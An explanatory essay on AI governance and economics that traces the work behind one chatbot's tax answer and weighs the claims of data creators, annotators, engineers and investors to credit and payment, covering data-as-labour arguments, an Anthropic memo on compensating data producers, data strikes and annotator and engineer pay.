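# Whose labour is a model's output, and how claims to credit shape AI governance

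## What goes into a model's output

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. A company or laboratory trains the program by running it over an enormous collection of existing writing and adjusting it to improve its predictions. Most people encounter these models through chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which they use to draft letters, write software or get advice. The text the model produces in response is its output.

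Many people contributed to a model's output. Data creators wrote the web pages, books and code in the training data, usually for some other purpose. Annotators were paid to label data, write example answers or rate the model's replies. Engineers built the system for the developer, the company that trains and sells the model, and investors paid for the computers. Any of these people can make an attribution claim, meaning a claim to part of the credit for an output or of the money it earns. Such claims now appear in copyright suits, union bargaining and plans to share AI wealth.

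### The making of one tax answer

Suppose a freelance illustrator in Ohio who draws in her spare room asks ChatGPT whether she can deduct part of her rent on her federal tax return. ChatGPT replies that she can if the room is her main place of business and she uses it regularly and only for work. It adds that she can deduct either the room's share of her actual costs or a flat rate per square foot.

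The earliest input to this reply was other people's writing. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than ten trillion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which EU law requires. The sources include Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, and pages that OpenAI's own crawler collected, including "legal and government resources". OpenAI does not list individual pages, but the text relevant to the illustrator's question presumably includes guidance from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), court opinions, accountants' blog posts and forum discussions among freelancers.

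These people wrote over many years. OpenAI dates its crawl from about March 2013 but states in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that it began collecting data around 2018, so the earlier date may refer to the age of the pages. Someone who explained the home-office rule online in 2014 could hardly have expected the explanation to train a chatbot. Later writers may have had a general idea that this could happen. A website's operator can use robots.txt, a file of instructions for automated visitors, to ask the crawler to stay away, but a person who answered a question on somebody else's forum can't make that choice.

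The IRS staff drew salaries, the accountants hoped to attract clients, and the forum members worked for free. Hardly anyone was paid for the use of the text in training. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) knew of no compensation to the people who wrote scraped web text, although publishers and platforms such as Reddit have sold licences.

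OpenAI gives size ranges and broad categories, but no proportions. Other developers are little better. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a review by the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) in Dublin, found the EU summaries vague and incomplete, and found none for 46 models. The non-profit Allen Institute for AI has disclosed much more about its smaller model, Olmo 3. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) released the data and code for every stage. Web pages made up 76.1 per cent of the tokens in the main text mix, academic PDFs 13.6 per cent and computer code 6.9 per cent. Wikipedia and its textbook project, Wikibooks, together made up 0.04 per cent. A commercial mix may look different, and a share of tokens is a poor guide to influence, but the figures give some idea of how much of the material comes from ordinary web pages.

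Sorting also affects whose work a model learns from. The Olmo team started with 252.6 billion web documents and removed spam, pages of unsuitable length and non-English text, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates cut that to 9.7 billion, and 3.15 billion ended up in the mix. Where several pages were nearly identical, the team kept the one that the crawler had fetched most recently, so if a tax site copied an accountant's explanation, the surviving version may well be the copy. The team also trained a program to pick out good pages, and its examples of good text included ELI5, a set of plain-language answers that Reddit users wrote for strangers. Those users influenced which other people's pages the model learned from, though probably none of them knew it.

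Pretraining turns the text into a model. The training program feeds in a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every token that might follow. The program then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the actual next token more probable. The model might at first give "regularly" a 5 per cent probability of following "you must use the room exclusively and", then a much higher one after training on thousands of similar passages. Each adjustment changes weights that the model also uses for other subjects, so no separate part of the finished model stores the accountant's blog post, though the model can reproduce some passages word for word.

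Salaried engineers do this work, and they know what it is for. The *Olmo 3* paper lists 67 authors. But most web pages have no machine-readable author information, as Kandpal and Raffel point out, so the names of the people who wrote the 3.15 billion documents were mostly lost at collection, if the pages ever gave them.

A model at this stage continues text but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the standard way to fix this. Developers first train the model on example questions with good answers. Next, people compare several of its replies to the same question, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict which reply they would prefer. The developers then train the main model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for departing too far from its earlier behaviour. Suppose an accountant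 compares two drafts for the illustrator and marks down the one that omits "exclusively". The reward model applies that judgement to a huge number of replies that no accountant reads. On instruction-following tasks, people preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model trained this way, to those of much larger models without such training.

Annotators know that they are training AI, and they are paid for it. Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories, offered independent contractors $100 to $150 an hour in its advertisement *Personal Accountant* to check and correct tax advice written by an AI, though Fortune (2026) found rates as low as $10 on the same platform. A later Mercor advertisement, *Tax Accountant / Specialist*, was for turning real tax work, including personal returns, into training data. Neither advertisement names the laboratory. OpenAI says it worked with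 "experienced professionals" on this kind of data, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes workers, engaged through outside platforms, who choose between replies and test the model's safety.

Models now do some of this work too. Olmo 3's reasoning version learned from about 2.25 million example answers, most written by other models. People wrote some of the questions, including 76,209 from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share. OpenAI lists three of its earlier models as sources of artificial training data for GPT-6 Astra, and it may also train on what people type into ChatGPT unless they opt out. An accountant who corrected an older model may have indirectly shaped a newer one, and the illustrator's own question could be used to train the next one.

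The model then practises on tasks with checkable answers. A program compares the model's answer with a reference answer and assigns a reward, in the simplest case 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) defines the aim as choosing the weights θ that maximise E[r(o)], the average reward r over the outputs o that the model produces for a set of questions. Calculating the tax bill of an invented household with known income and expenses would suit this kind of practice well, because there is only one correct answer. People write many of the problems and reference answers, some for pay and some for other reasons, as with old mathematics contests. According to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the method, developers often skip preference ratings for reasoning and agent work and go straight to checkable tasks.

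The evidence is mixed on whether human work drops out at this point. According to the same guide, practice can only strengthen attempts the model already makes, so it depends on what the model learned in earlier stages. But when Ettinger and colleagues ran Olmo 3's practice stage for another 21 days on the same problems, adding computing time but no new human writing, the model's score on a 2025 mathematics contest rose from 72.5 to 78.1 per cent. Its score on one test of general chat fell by about five points.

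All of this work requires computers. Training Olmo 3's larger model occupied 1,024 specialised processors for roughly 56 days, at a cost of $2.75 million if each processor-hour is priced at $2. Producing the text model took more than 90 per cent of the computing, and the practice stages added to that. The dollar figure excludes salaries and the research done before the run. The price of the computing helps cover the wages or fees of the people who designed the chips and built the data centres. At a commercial developer, the investors who advance the money expect a return.

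The illustrator makes the last contribution. She states in her prompt that she is self-employed. Without that fact, the right answer could be different, because an employee who works from home generally cannot take the federal deduction. She knows what she is contributing and is not paid for it, and if she has a subscription, she pays to use ChatGPT. If ChatGPT also searches the web before it replies, whoever wrote a page it opens contributes directly to this one answer, apart from any contribution through training.

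### Labour, capital and what is left over

Arguments about who should gain from a model's output borrow terms from economics, and a bakery illustrates most of them. Labour is work that people do, such as the baker's morning at the counter. Capital is a produced asset that yields income to its owner, such as the oven or, on the usual economic reading, a trained model. Embodied labour is past work whose effects persist in a product or machine. The people who built the oven finished years ago, but every loaf still depends on their work. Their pay came out of the price of the oven. Most web text used to train models was never sold this way, which is one reason the comparison between ovens and models is contested.

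Economic rent is income above what it takes to bring a resource into use. If the bakery's landlord would accept $1,000 a month rather than leave the shop empty, but can charge $3,000 because the shop is beside a busy station, the extra $2,000 is economic rent, which the landlord did nothing in particular to produce.

A good is non-rival when many people can use it at once without using it up, as they can a recipe but not a loaf of bread. *Identifying the Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Copyright Policy* (Lutes, 2025), a volume by economists convened by the US Copyright Office, explains the consequence for creative work. Because copying a book costs almost nothing, unrestricted copying drives its price towards zero, and the writer may not recover the high cost of writing it. Copyright lets the writer charge more, at the expense of readers and of later writers who want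 to build on the book. A trained model has much the same cost structure, since training it is expensive and copying its weights is cheap.

Kandpal and Raffel estimated what it would cost to hire people to write the training data of 64 models from scratch, typing at 30 words a minute for $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. The result was generally 10 to 1,000 times the cost of the training runs. At that wage, an accountant's 2,000-word blog post about home offices would cost about $4, which is far too little for an accountant's time, so the estimate probably understates the work embodied in the data. It is a weaker guide to what developers owe, because the post already existed, its author had their own reasons for writing it, and copying it did not use it up.

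AI surplus is the value that AI creates beyond the cost of the resources used to produce it. If the illustrator would have paid up to $60 for her answer, and the computing, wages and part of the training cost come to $2, the surplus is $58. If her subscription works out at $3 for this question, she keeps $57 and the developer gets $1. A payment to the people who wrote about the home-office rule would come out of the developer's share if the price and other costs stayed the same, or out of the illustrator's share if the developer raised the price to fund it.

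### Four questions in the word "whose"

Asking whose work the tax answer is may mean asking who caused it, which is a factual question about whether the reply would have been different without a given person. Removing one blog post from the training data would probably change nothing, because so many other pages state the same rule, but removing all of those pages would ruin the answer. Similar wording does little to prove that a document caused the reply. In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) present a tool that finds word-for-word matches between an Olmo model's reply and 3.2 billion training documents in about four and a half seconds. They warn users not to treat a match as evidence that the document caused the reply.

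Who deserves credit is a moral judgement that depends on effort, skill and intention. A spammer's page may well be a cause of a model's wrong answer, but the spammer deserves no credit for it. Legal title depends on statutes and contracts, which can assign ownership to someone who did none of the work, as when an employer owns what its staff write. A society may decide who should receive the money on grounds such as need or good incentives, regardless of who made what.

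The questions of who caused a model's output, who deserves credit for it, who holds copyright and who should be paid can have different answers even in a small case. Suppose an IRS employee wrote a clear explanation of the home-office rule in 2014, thousands of websites copied it, and ChatGPT's reply follows it closely. The employee is then one cause of the reply. Suppose also that years later a contract accountant noticed that draft replies kept leaving out the word "exclusively" and corrected them. Many people would give the accountant most of the credit for the reply being right. Nobody holds copyright in the explanation, because US law gives no copyright in what federal employees write as part of their job (copyright in the reply itself is a separate matter). OpenAI receives the subscription money, but someone might argue that part of it should go to the taxpayers who funded the guidance,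 even though they didn't write the explanation or correct the replies.

People answer these questions in four ways. Some say that the model could not exist without the work of data creators, and that developers owe them a share of its earnings. Others put annotators and engineers first because they worked on the model itself and made it useful. A third group holds that language, science and public institutions are a common inheritance, so a large part of the gains belongs to society. Defenders of capital answer that a model is an asset like any other, and that its output is a return to those who paid for it, who owe nothing beyond the wages and prices already agreed.

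## The claim of the people whose work is in the training data

The idea that companies should pay people for data is older than chatbots. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist known for early work on virtual reality, developed it in his book *Who Owns the Future?* (2013). One of his examples was automatic translation, which at the time relied on huge numbers of sentences that human translators had translated. In Lanier's view, those translators did part of the work each time somebody used a translation program. The company that ran the program paid the translators nothing, and they lost customers as it improved. Lanier wanted computer networks to keep track of where data came from and send its maker a tiny payment at each use. People would earn money even from their social media posts.

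### Data as capital and data as labour

Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues (2018) argued in *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* that companies had little reason to start paying. Lanier co-wrote the paper with the economist Glen Weyl, then also at Microsoft, and three others. Companies typically treat user data as capital that they create by observing willing people. On this view, a search engine's record of what people click is an asset much like its servers. But if data is at least partly labour, the people who click and post helped to make the asset. According to Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, ignoring this contribution gives people less reason to supply good data, makes the gains unequal, and increases fear of automation. The last point makes sense if people can see a program doing their job but can't see that it depends on them.

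They blamed the low price of data partly on monopsony, the power of one or a few buyers to hold down what they pay. Suppose a platform receives a million posts a year for nothing. By offering ten cents a post, it could attract 50,000 more, each worth 50 cents to it, or $25,000 altogether. But if it has to pay everybody the same rate, it will owe $105,000 for all 1,050,000 posts, so it makes no offer. Nobody writes the extra posts, even though they would have been worth more to the platform than their writers wanted to be paid. If the platform had strong rivals, it might have to pay anyway to stop its contributors from leaving.

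A buyer can avoid this problem by paying only for new material, and AI developers now do roughly that. They hire accountants through firms like Mercor to write and correct answers, and pay nothing for most of the web pages they already have. This practice weakens the argument that free data leads to too little good data, at least for the kinds of data developers can commission, but it doesn't address the complaint that the gains go to the wrong people.

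Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues named competition, a data labour movement and regulation as forces that could restore the balance between companies and the people who contribute data. Competing companies would bid for the same contributors. A labour movement would let contributors bargain as a group, and regulators could set terms that the two sides would not reach on their own.

Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner made a longer case in *Radical Markets* (2018). They compared data work with housework and with the cultural contributions of African Americans, which others had long used without proper recognition or pay. They also answered the objection that one more person's data is worth almost nothing because extra observations improve a statistical estimate less and less. They replied that this is true of a single fixed task, but that more data can also make a harder task possible. A system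 might need far more photographs to recognise what a person is doing than to detect a face, so the later photographs could be worth more than the earlier ones.

### Why language models strengthen the claim

These arguments were mostly about the users of search engines and social networks. The claim is stronger in some ways for language models, because their training data includes novels, news reports, textbooks and software that people plainly worked to produce. The data is also hard to replace. Kandpal and Raffel estimate that paying people to write it again would generally cost far more than the training runs.

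The text that customers pay developers for can also replace what the data creators wrote, because it is the same kind of product. The illustrator who gets the home-office rule from ChatGPT may never see the blog of the accountant who explained it in 2014, let alone become a client. The accountant then loses some of the benefit that made the post worth writing.

ChatGPT could still answer tax questions if any one page about tax were removed from its training data, but not if all of them were. Suppose 10,000 people wrote those pages, and OpenAI would lose $50 million a year if ChatGPT could not answer tax questions. If removing any one person's pages changes nothing, each person's marginal contribution is zero, and so is the sum of all 10,000. But the group's contribution is $50 million a year, or $5,000 each if they split it equally. A developer who negotiates with them one at a time can offer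 each almost nothing. If they negotiated as a group and could withhold their pages, they could ask for up to $50 million a year.

In *A Sustainable AI Economy Needs Data Deals That Work for Generators*, Jia, Oala and colleagues (2026) examined 73 public data deals and found that most of the value went to aggregators, with documented royalties to creators "rounding to zero".

### The Anthropic memo

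In the summer of 2021, a few months after Anthropic's founding, a memo titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers" circulated among the company's leaders. It later became public as an exhibit in Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action by book authors. RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026) gives the fullest description of the memo. RadicalxChange, an advocacy group that Weyl founded, favours paying for data, so it may well have quoted the memo selectively.

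Nobody has publicly established who wrote the memo. In March 2026, RadicalxChange's *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* credited it to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. The group's later essay calls the author unknown and describes margin notes by Amodei, the co-founder Chris Olah and the researcher Andy Jones. The later account is probably more reliable, because it is more specific and drops a claim that suited RadicalxChange. Some of the words the March account attributed to Amodei may come from these notes rather than the memo. A court order of January 15, 2026 made many of the case's documents public, but the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing and Other Pending Motions* (2026) lists no exhibit under the memo's title and does not help identify the author.

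The paper argued that "large, centralized actors" were training AI on the labour of many scattered people, keeping the profits, and in the long run making that labour obsolete. It predicted that if nothing changed, AI companies would become more unpopular but keep taking the data, creators would get angry and try to wall off their work, and governments would crack down, probably on AI in general rather than on this practice. RadicalxChange believes all of this is now happening.

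The memo proposed giving data producers a fraction of the profits from the model they had helped to train. Contributors would hold equity in the model, much as shareholders do in a company, in proportion to what they had put in. Suppose a model made a profit of $1 billion, the contributors together owned a tenth of it, and one accountant's posts earned a millionth of that stake. The accountant would receive $100 that year, and more if the model became more profitable. The author described the result as "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, then as a norm, and eventually because the law required it.

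RadicalxChange prefers a stake to a cash transfer, partly because a later government can cancel a transfer more easily than it can take away property. Part-owners also have a reason to keep their work available to developers and to want the model to succeed. To set the size of each stake, RadicalxChange would start from the mix of sources in the training data, since tracing every document's effect is too expensive.

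Amodei seems to have liked the idea but doubted that it would come about smoothly. According to RadicalxChange, he wrote in the margin that the industry might eventually reach this arrangement on its own, "but not without a bunch of hatred, threats, and mutual acrimony", and that the aim was to avoid that by proposing it at the start. The March account also quotes a warning about "collective action problems or blunt government action". RadicalxChange's own explanation, which is not quoted from the memo, is that no company can afford to pay for data while its competitors train on the same material for free. This is plausible, because although a share of profits would not make each answer more expensive to produce, it would leave less for investors, who could put their money into a rival instead. Jones compared the situation to farming and forestry, where many suppliers sell to a few large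 buyers and market structures prevent any one buyer from taking all the value. In the United States, for example, farmers' cooperatives may bargain together without breaking antitrust law.

According to RadicalxChange, no AI company has adopted the proposal or made it publicly. In a 2023 copyright filing, Anthropic described training as deriving "facts, patterns, relationships, concepts, and other uncopyrightable information" from the data. Its stock-market prospectus defended its use of training data as fair use, according to *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data*, a post on the copyright blog ChatGPTIsEatingtheWorld (2026). A company can, without contradiction, believe that it owes nothing in law and still think that payment would be fair or prudent.

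Anthropic and Amodei now propose sharing the gains with the public or with displaced workers. Fortune reported in June 2026 that Amodei had suggested a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour, funded by taxes on "relevant companies" or on capital gains. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* comes closer to the memo's "basic capital". For a scenario with 5 per cent unemployment, it proposes opening existing capital accounts to more people and widening the choice of what they may hold, noting that these accounts cannot now hold a stake in AI companies. But neither plan would give a prolific data creator more than someone who had never written anything.

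### Data strikes and data leverage

If companies won't offer payment, creators need some way to press for it. *Data Leverage* (2021), by the computer scientist Nick Vincent and co-authors, defines data leverage as the power people have over companies that depend on their data, and describes three ways to use it. In a data strike, people stop using a service, or use it through a privacy filter, so that the company loses their data. In data poisoning, they supply false or harmful data. In conscious data contribution, they give their data to a competitor whose conduct they prefer.

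In 2019 Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated strikes against recommender systems, the programs that suggest films or products, and found that withholding data could be effective and could strengthen an ordinary boycott. If enough people withdraw their film ratings, the suggestions get worse for the customers who stay. Posner and Weyl had already pointed out that a platform's users are both its customers and its data workers, so when they strike, the platform loses revenue as well as data.

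Language models are harder to strike against. If our accountant deletes the 2014 blog post today, the copies on other websites remain, and so does whatever existing models learned from it. Strikers would need a right to have their data deleted, and someone would have to stop companies from using models already trained on it. European law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, but as the business ethicist Julian David Jonker points out in *Is Data Labor?* (Jonker, 2024), such a right does not help them coordinate. Developers can also replace some human writing with text from other models. A newspaper is in a better position than the accountant because developers also want its future reporting.

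A strike also needs many people to join. Data unions could organise them, and one already exists in the Netherlands, but a union needs enough committed members to make its threats credible. The Bartz case suggests that creators can act together when the law gives them a way. Charles Graeber, one of the three main plaintiffs, was proud that "a ragtag bunch of authors" had held together as a class, NPR reported in *Authors have mixed feelings about the $1.5B Anthropic copyright infringement ruling* (2026). The class included more than 300,000 writers. Their leverage came from Anthropic's piracy rather than from withholding data. The court had found that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*. An author whose books Anthropic had bought and scanned could not have made the same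 claim.

### Whether making data is work

Jonker's main question is whether the people who supply data are workers. He argues that in everyday life we treat an activity as work when it is important enough to take priority over other things and requires enough effort to deserve pay and recognition. He imagines Joti, an investment analyst who is playing Call of Duty when her spouse calls her to dinner. If she says she is busy, her spouse can fairly reply that she is only playing a video game. Johan, a professional player, may be practising the same manoeuvre, but his spouse can't dismiss it that way. The spouse can still complain that Johan is working at dinner time.

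Most data looks more like Joti's game than Johan's practice. A professor who types a query into a search engine is working for the university, and the query also gives the search company data. Hardly anybody would say the professor also works for the search company. The query took little extra effort and has a negligible effect on the search engine.

Jonker thinks everyday ideas about work explain why treating data as labour sounds odd, but he does not reject the proposal on these grounds. He argues that labour law exists mainly because workers have little bargaining power, and that people who supply data are in a similar position. Most people must sell their labour to live, and most internet users can hardly avoid handing over data. An employer usually copes better with losing a worker than the worker does with losing the job, and losing one user barely affects a large platform. Employment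 contracts also can't specify every task in advance, which gives employers discretion they may abuse. Platforms have similar discretion, since their terms often let them keep data and find new uses for it later. Jonker concludes that the law should protect people who supply data in some of the ways it protects workers, for instance by supporting data unions and strikes, whether or not anyone calls them workers.

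This argument fits language models fairly well. Someone who answered tax questions on a forum in 2014 had no say over a use that nobody had mentioned. But the argument also casts doubt on some of the proposed remedies. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues hoped that competition would raise the price of data, while Jonker thinks that individual users would remain weak even with many platforms, because no platform would need any particular user. In the tax example, ten developers competing for the 10,000 writers might still ignore any one writer. Jonker is also sceptical of individual ownership rights, which people would probably sell or give away. Contributors could do the same with the memo's equity if they were free to sell it. RadicalxChange itself warns against handing shares in AI companies directly to the public, because well-placed buyers in 1990s Russia quickly bought citizens' shares in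 state enterprises at low prices.

Another objection is that although the original writing took work, the training data is a by-product of it. The accountant wanted clients and the forum member enjoyed helping strangers, so both might have written the same words if nobody had built a language model. Paying them now can't cause them to write what they have already written, so any payment would be economic rent.

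One reply is that by-products often have a price. A sawmill cuts logs to make planks, but it can also sell the sawdust. This doesn't show that everyone who makes a by-product deserves payment. The sawmill gets paid because it can keep the sawdust until somebody buys it, while the forum member could not keep the answer from a crawler. The comparison therefore supports Jonker's point about bargaining power better than it supports a claim based on effort.

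Defenders of data creators can also point to what annotators do. When an accountant working through Mercor writes a clear explanation of the home-office rule, everybody agrees that this is work. A forum member may have written the same explanation with the same care, and a model may learn just as much from it. A developer would answer that it pays the accountant to produce something that does not yet exist. That explains well why it pays only the accountant, but it does not show that the forum member's answer was not work. Parents also do much unpaid work for their own reasons, as Posner and Weyl's comparison with housework suggests.

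The most practical reply is that people may stop writing what future models would learn from. If people stop visiting the accountant's blog because ChatGPT answers their questions, the accountant may not bother to explain the next change in the tax rules. Forum members may leave once nobody reads their answers. Developers could commission some replacements, but they would have to know what was missing, and much of the web's value lies in details that nobody thought to ask for. This is a serious reason to pay for new writing. How much it matters depends on whether writers do stop and how far commissioned and artificial data can fill the gap.

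The by-product objection is therefore strongest against payment for clicks, search queries and old forum posts. It is much weaker against payment for novelists and reporters, who wrote for money and whose readers may now turn to a chatbot. Even for them, the need to encourage future writing does not by itself justify payment for finished work. Justifying that payment requires a moral argument, such as John Locke's view that people gain a claim to what they mix their labour with.

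## The claim of annotators and engineers

If people gain a claim to what they mix their labour with, their claim depends on what they were working on. The accountant who explained home offices in 2014 was working on a blog, whereas annotators and engineers work on the model itself, which makes their part in its output easier to recognise. But it also gives the developer an obvious reason to reject any further claim, since it has already paid them for that work.

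### How annotators change a model

OpenAI's InstructGPT shows how much a few annotators can improve a model. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI chose 40 contractors with a screening test. The contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked answers for about 33,000, a tiny amount of data compared with the text used in pretraining. Yet judges preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, the judges preferred InstructGPT's answer 85 per cent of the time.

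The judges were also contractors, but those who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This suggests that the judges weren't just favouring a model that copied their own taste.

The training also affected subjects that the contractors had barely touched. InstructGPT got better at following instructions about computer code, and sometimes in languages other than English, although few of its training examples involved either. Similarly, if accountants keep marking down tax replies that leave out a condition, the model may learn to state conditions in general, including when somebody asks about a building permit.

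Annotators strongly influence what the model treats as a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues say that their method fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people", mostly the contractors and OpenAI's researchers. Anthropic's early raters were also a narrow group. According to *Decoding Alignment* (2025), they all lived in the United States, 68 per cent were white and more than 70 per cent had a degree.

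These results are weaker evidence that annotators gave the model its knowledge. Thirteen thousand examples are too few to teach a model tax law, history and programming, but they can teach a model that has already read about tax law to answer a question about it. Still, free material was a poor substitute for the contractors' work. Ouyang and colleagues also trained separate copies of GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks that academics had assembled. Against the same baseline model, InstructGPT won 73 per cent of the time, while each of these copies won less than 30 per cent.

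### Why this work is hard to see

In *Ghost Work* (2019), the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri use the term "ghost work" for paid work that people do behind services that look automatic. They spent five years studying workers in the United States and India, many of whom found tasks such as writing subtitles or spotting offensive pictures through sites like Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Harvard Law School's *The hidden labor supporting algorithms* reports a talk in which Gray said that companies often sell this work as "the magic button of the Internet". Customers who don't know about the workers give the software all the credit and can't object to the workers' conditions.

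Gray and Suri found some advantages to ghost work. Workers can hide their race or disability from people who might discriminate against them, according to Jotwell, a site where legal scholars review each other's work. But they spend much of their time, unpaid, looking for tasks and vetting clients, and an automated system can dismiss them or withhold their pay with no appeal. Hourly rates overstate earnings because they leave out the unpaid time. An annotator who spends 30 hours on tasks at $50 an hour and 10 hours finding them earns $37.50 an hour.

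Later researchers make a similar argument about AI training. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) draws on Milagros Miceli and Julian Posada, who argue that undervaluing data work feeds the demand for more and cheaper data, and that keeping it invisible makes AI look fully automated and neutral. *Data Work in Egypt* (2026) goes further and says that underpaid, insecure workers do most of the labour needed to produce AI. This may well be true of the hours worked, but those hours need not account for most of the value.

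### What annotators earn

There is no good count of the world's annotators. By one estimate, 1.9 million people in Kenya do some kind of digital work, but many of their jobs have nothing to do with AI.

Some of the better recent evidence on pay also comes from Kenya. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair et al., 2026) reports a December 2025 survey of 134 data workers there. The researchers sent ten questions through the messaging channel of a local workers' collective and did not pay people to reply. Of the respondents, 120 labelled data and 67 moderated content, and many did both. The most common pay was $200 to $300 a month, against a national average of $540, and about half of the respondents worked 40 to 60 hours a week. At $250 a month, a 50-hour week pays about $1.15 an hour. Eighty-nine respondents reported seeing graphic content at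 work, 60 of them every day.

People who join the channel of a workers' collective may have more complaints than other workers, so these figures are not averages for Kenya. They also combine AI training with content moderation, and some of the graphic material probably came from social media. Seventy-nine people said they had worked directly for a large technology company at some point, and 51 named OpenAI, though some may have been counting work through a contractor. The low pay is consistent with other reporting. *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026) describes underpaid Kenyans, some of them organised as the Data Labelers Association, who do the work behind AI training, moderation and sex chatbots.

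Expert annotation is a separate market with much higher advertised pay. AITraining.jobs' *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* puts the median advertised rate on December 5, 2026 at $50 an hour, based on 3,262 rates from 49 platforms. That is more than 40 times the $1.15 an hour in the Kenyan example. Rates vary widely even for similar work. For law, medicine and finance jobs open to US residents, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* lists one platform at $300 an hour and another at $24. These are advertised rates from a job board with an interest in attracting applicants, and they don't show how many hours of work people get.

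Skill explains part of the gap, since few people can check a tax return. Access probably explains some of it too, because only 18 per cent of the listed jobs were open to people anywhere in the world. A high rate also does not mean that the worker is in a strong position. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes a workforce that includes laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees who are struggling to find jobs.

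*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of earlier studies, found that several industry teams had tried to treat annotators better through new pay structures, mental health support and better communication with engineers. Much of this evidence comes from surveys and interviews with people inside the industry, who may know more about a new policy than about whether it reaches a worker in Nairobi.

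### What engineers add

The engineers' case starts from the fact that anybody can download Common Crawl, or the data and code the Allen Institute used for Olmo 3. If most of a model's value lay in the text, many people could have built something like GPT-6 Astra. They lack the computers, but also the skill to decide what to keep, how to train on it and what to do when training goes wrong. The Olmo team kept about one in 80 of the web documents it started with. OpenAI's researchers found a way to make a small model more useful than one a hundred times its size. They needed the contractors to do it, but the contractors would not have come up with the method by ranking answers.

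This is a good argument that engineers contribute a great deal, but a weaker one that writers contribute little, because skill and text are both necessary. A data creator could also reply that the text is "freely available" only because developers took it without paying, which is what is in dispute.

The engineers' pay depends more on how scarce they are. An engineer who leaves takes their skill to a competitor, while the forum member's old answers stay where they are. *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) describes a researcher who left Meta in September 2026, one year after joining on a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion. Very few people can bargain for that much, but the package gives some idea of what developers will pay for the person they want.

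### Engineers as owners

Kabir calculates that Anthropic's employee compensation averaged about $107,000 per person per month in the third quarter of 2026. The Kenyan worker on $250 a month would take about 35 years to earn that much. The average covers all staff, including lawyers and recruiters as well as engineers.

Much of the pay at AI companies comes as stock. The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee* puts the cost of OpenAI's stock awards at 46 per cent of its revenue, compared with an average of about 6 per cent at 18 technology companies. The award is often an option, which is a right to buy shares later at a price fixed when the option is granted. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filings that Anthropic's employees held about 1.8 billion options at an average price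 of $2.91, plus more than 1.1 billion other stock awards. When Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, an employee with 10,000 options at that average price had gained about $800,000.

*Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth over $40 million* (Fore, 2026) reports that the staff's holdings were worth an estimated $232 billion when the company was valued at $1.5 trillion. That was about 15 per cent of the company, or roughly $44 million per employee. The seven co-founders had about $19.9 billion each. The average is a poor guide to what a typical employee had, because one estimate that Cameron cites puts at most 2,800 of the roughly 5,300 employees above $10 million. Most of this wealth was still on paper, since staff other than the founders could sell no more than a tenth of their stock on the first day.

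Stock makes it harder to say how much of the money goes to labour and how much to capital. Suppose an engineer receives $1 million of stock as pay, and its value grows to $20 million. The first $1 million is payment for work. The other $19 million looks like a return on capital, because an outside investor who bought the same shares on the same day would have made as much. But the engineer may have helped to cause that growth, and no one can tell from the share price how much of it came from the engineer, the annotators or the people who paid for the computers. Most of the $232 billion could therefore be counted as either pay for labour or a return on capital.

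Investors bear part of the cost of paying staff in shares. If a company has 900 shares and issues another 100 to its staff, the existing owners' stake falls from 100 to 90 per cent. They accept this because they expect the company to be worth more with those employees than without them. The division between labour and capital at AI companies therefore depends partly on bargaining, and engineers have bargained well. But they have less control than their wealth might suggest. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by its co-founders holds 50.1 per cent of the votes on most shareholder matters, while a special class of shares for other employees carries votes only on certain limited matters.

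Stock also depends more on employment than on contribution. A recruiter who joined Anthropic early may have become very rich without ever training a model. An accountant who corrected thousands of tax answers through an outside platform would normally have received an hourly fee and no stock.

### Whether an agreed wage settles the claim

A developer can reply that it offered a price for the accountant's time, the accountant accepted, and both sides did what they had promised. The accountant keeps the $120 an hour even if the model fails, while the investors may lose everything. An accountant who later asks for a share of the profits is asking to be rewarded for a risk the investors took. The lawyers who wrote training memos for Ross Intelligence, the company sued in Thomson Reuters v. Ross, presumably didn't have to return their fees when it shut down. And if anyone could reopen a deal whenever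 the product did well, developers couldn't predict their costs.

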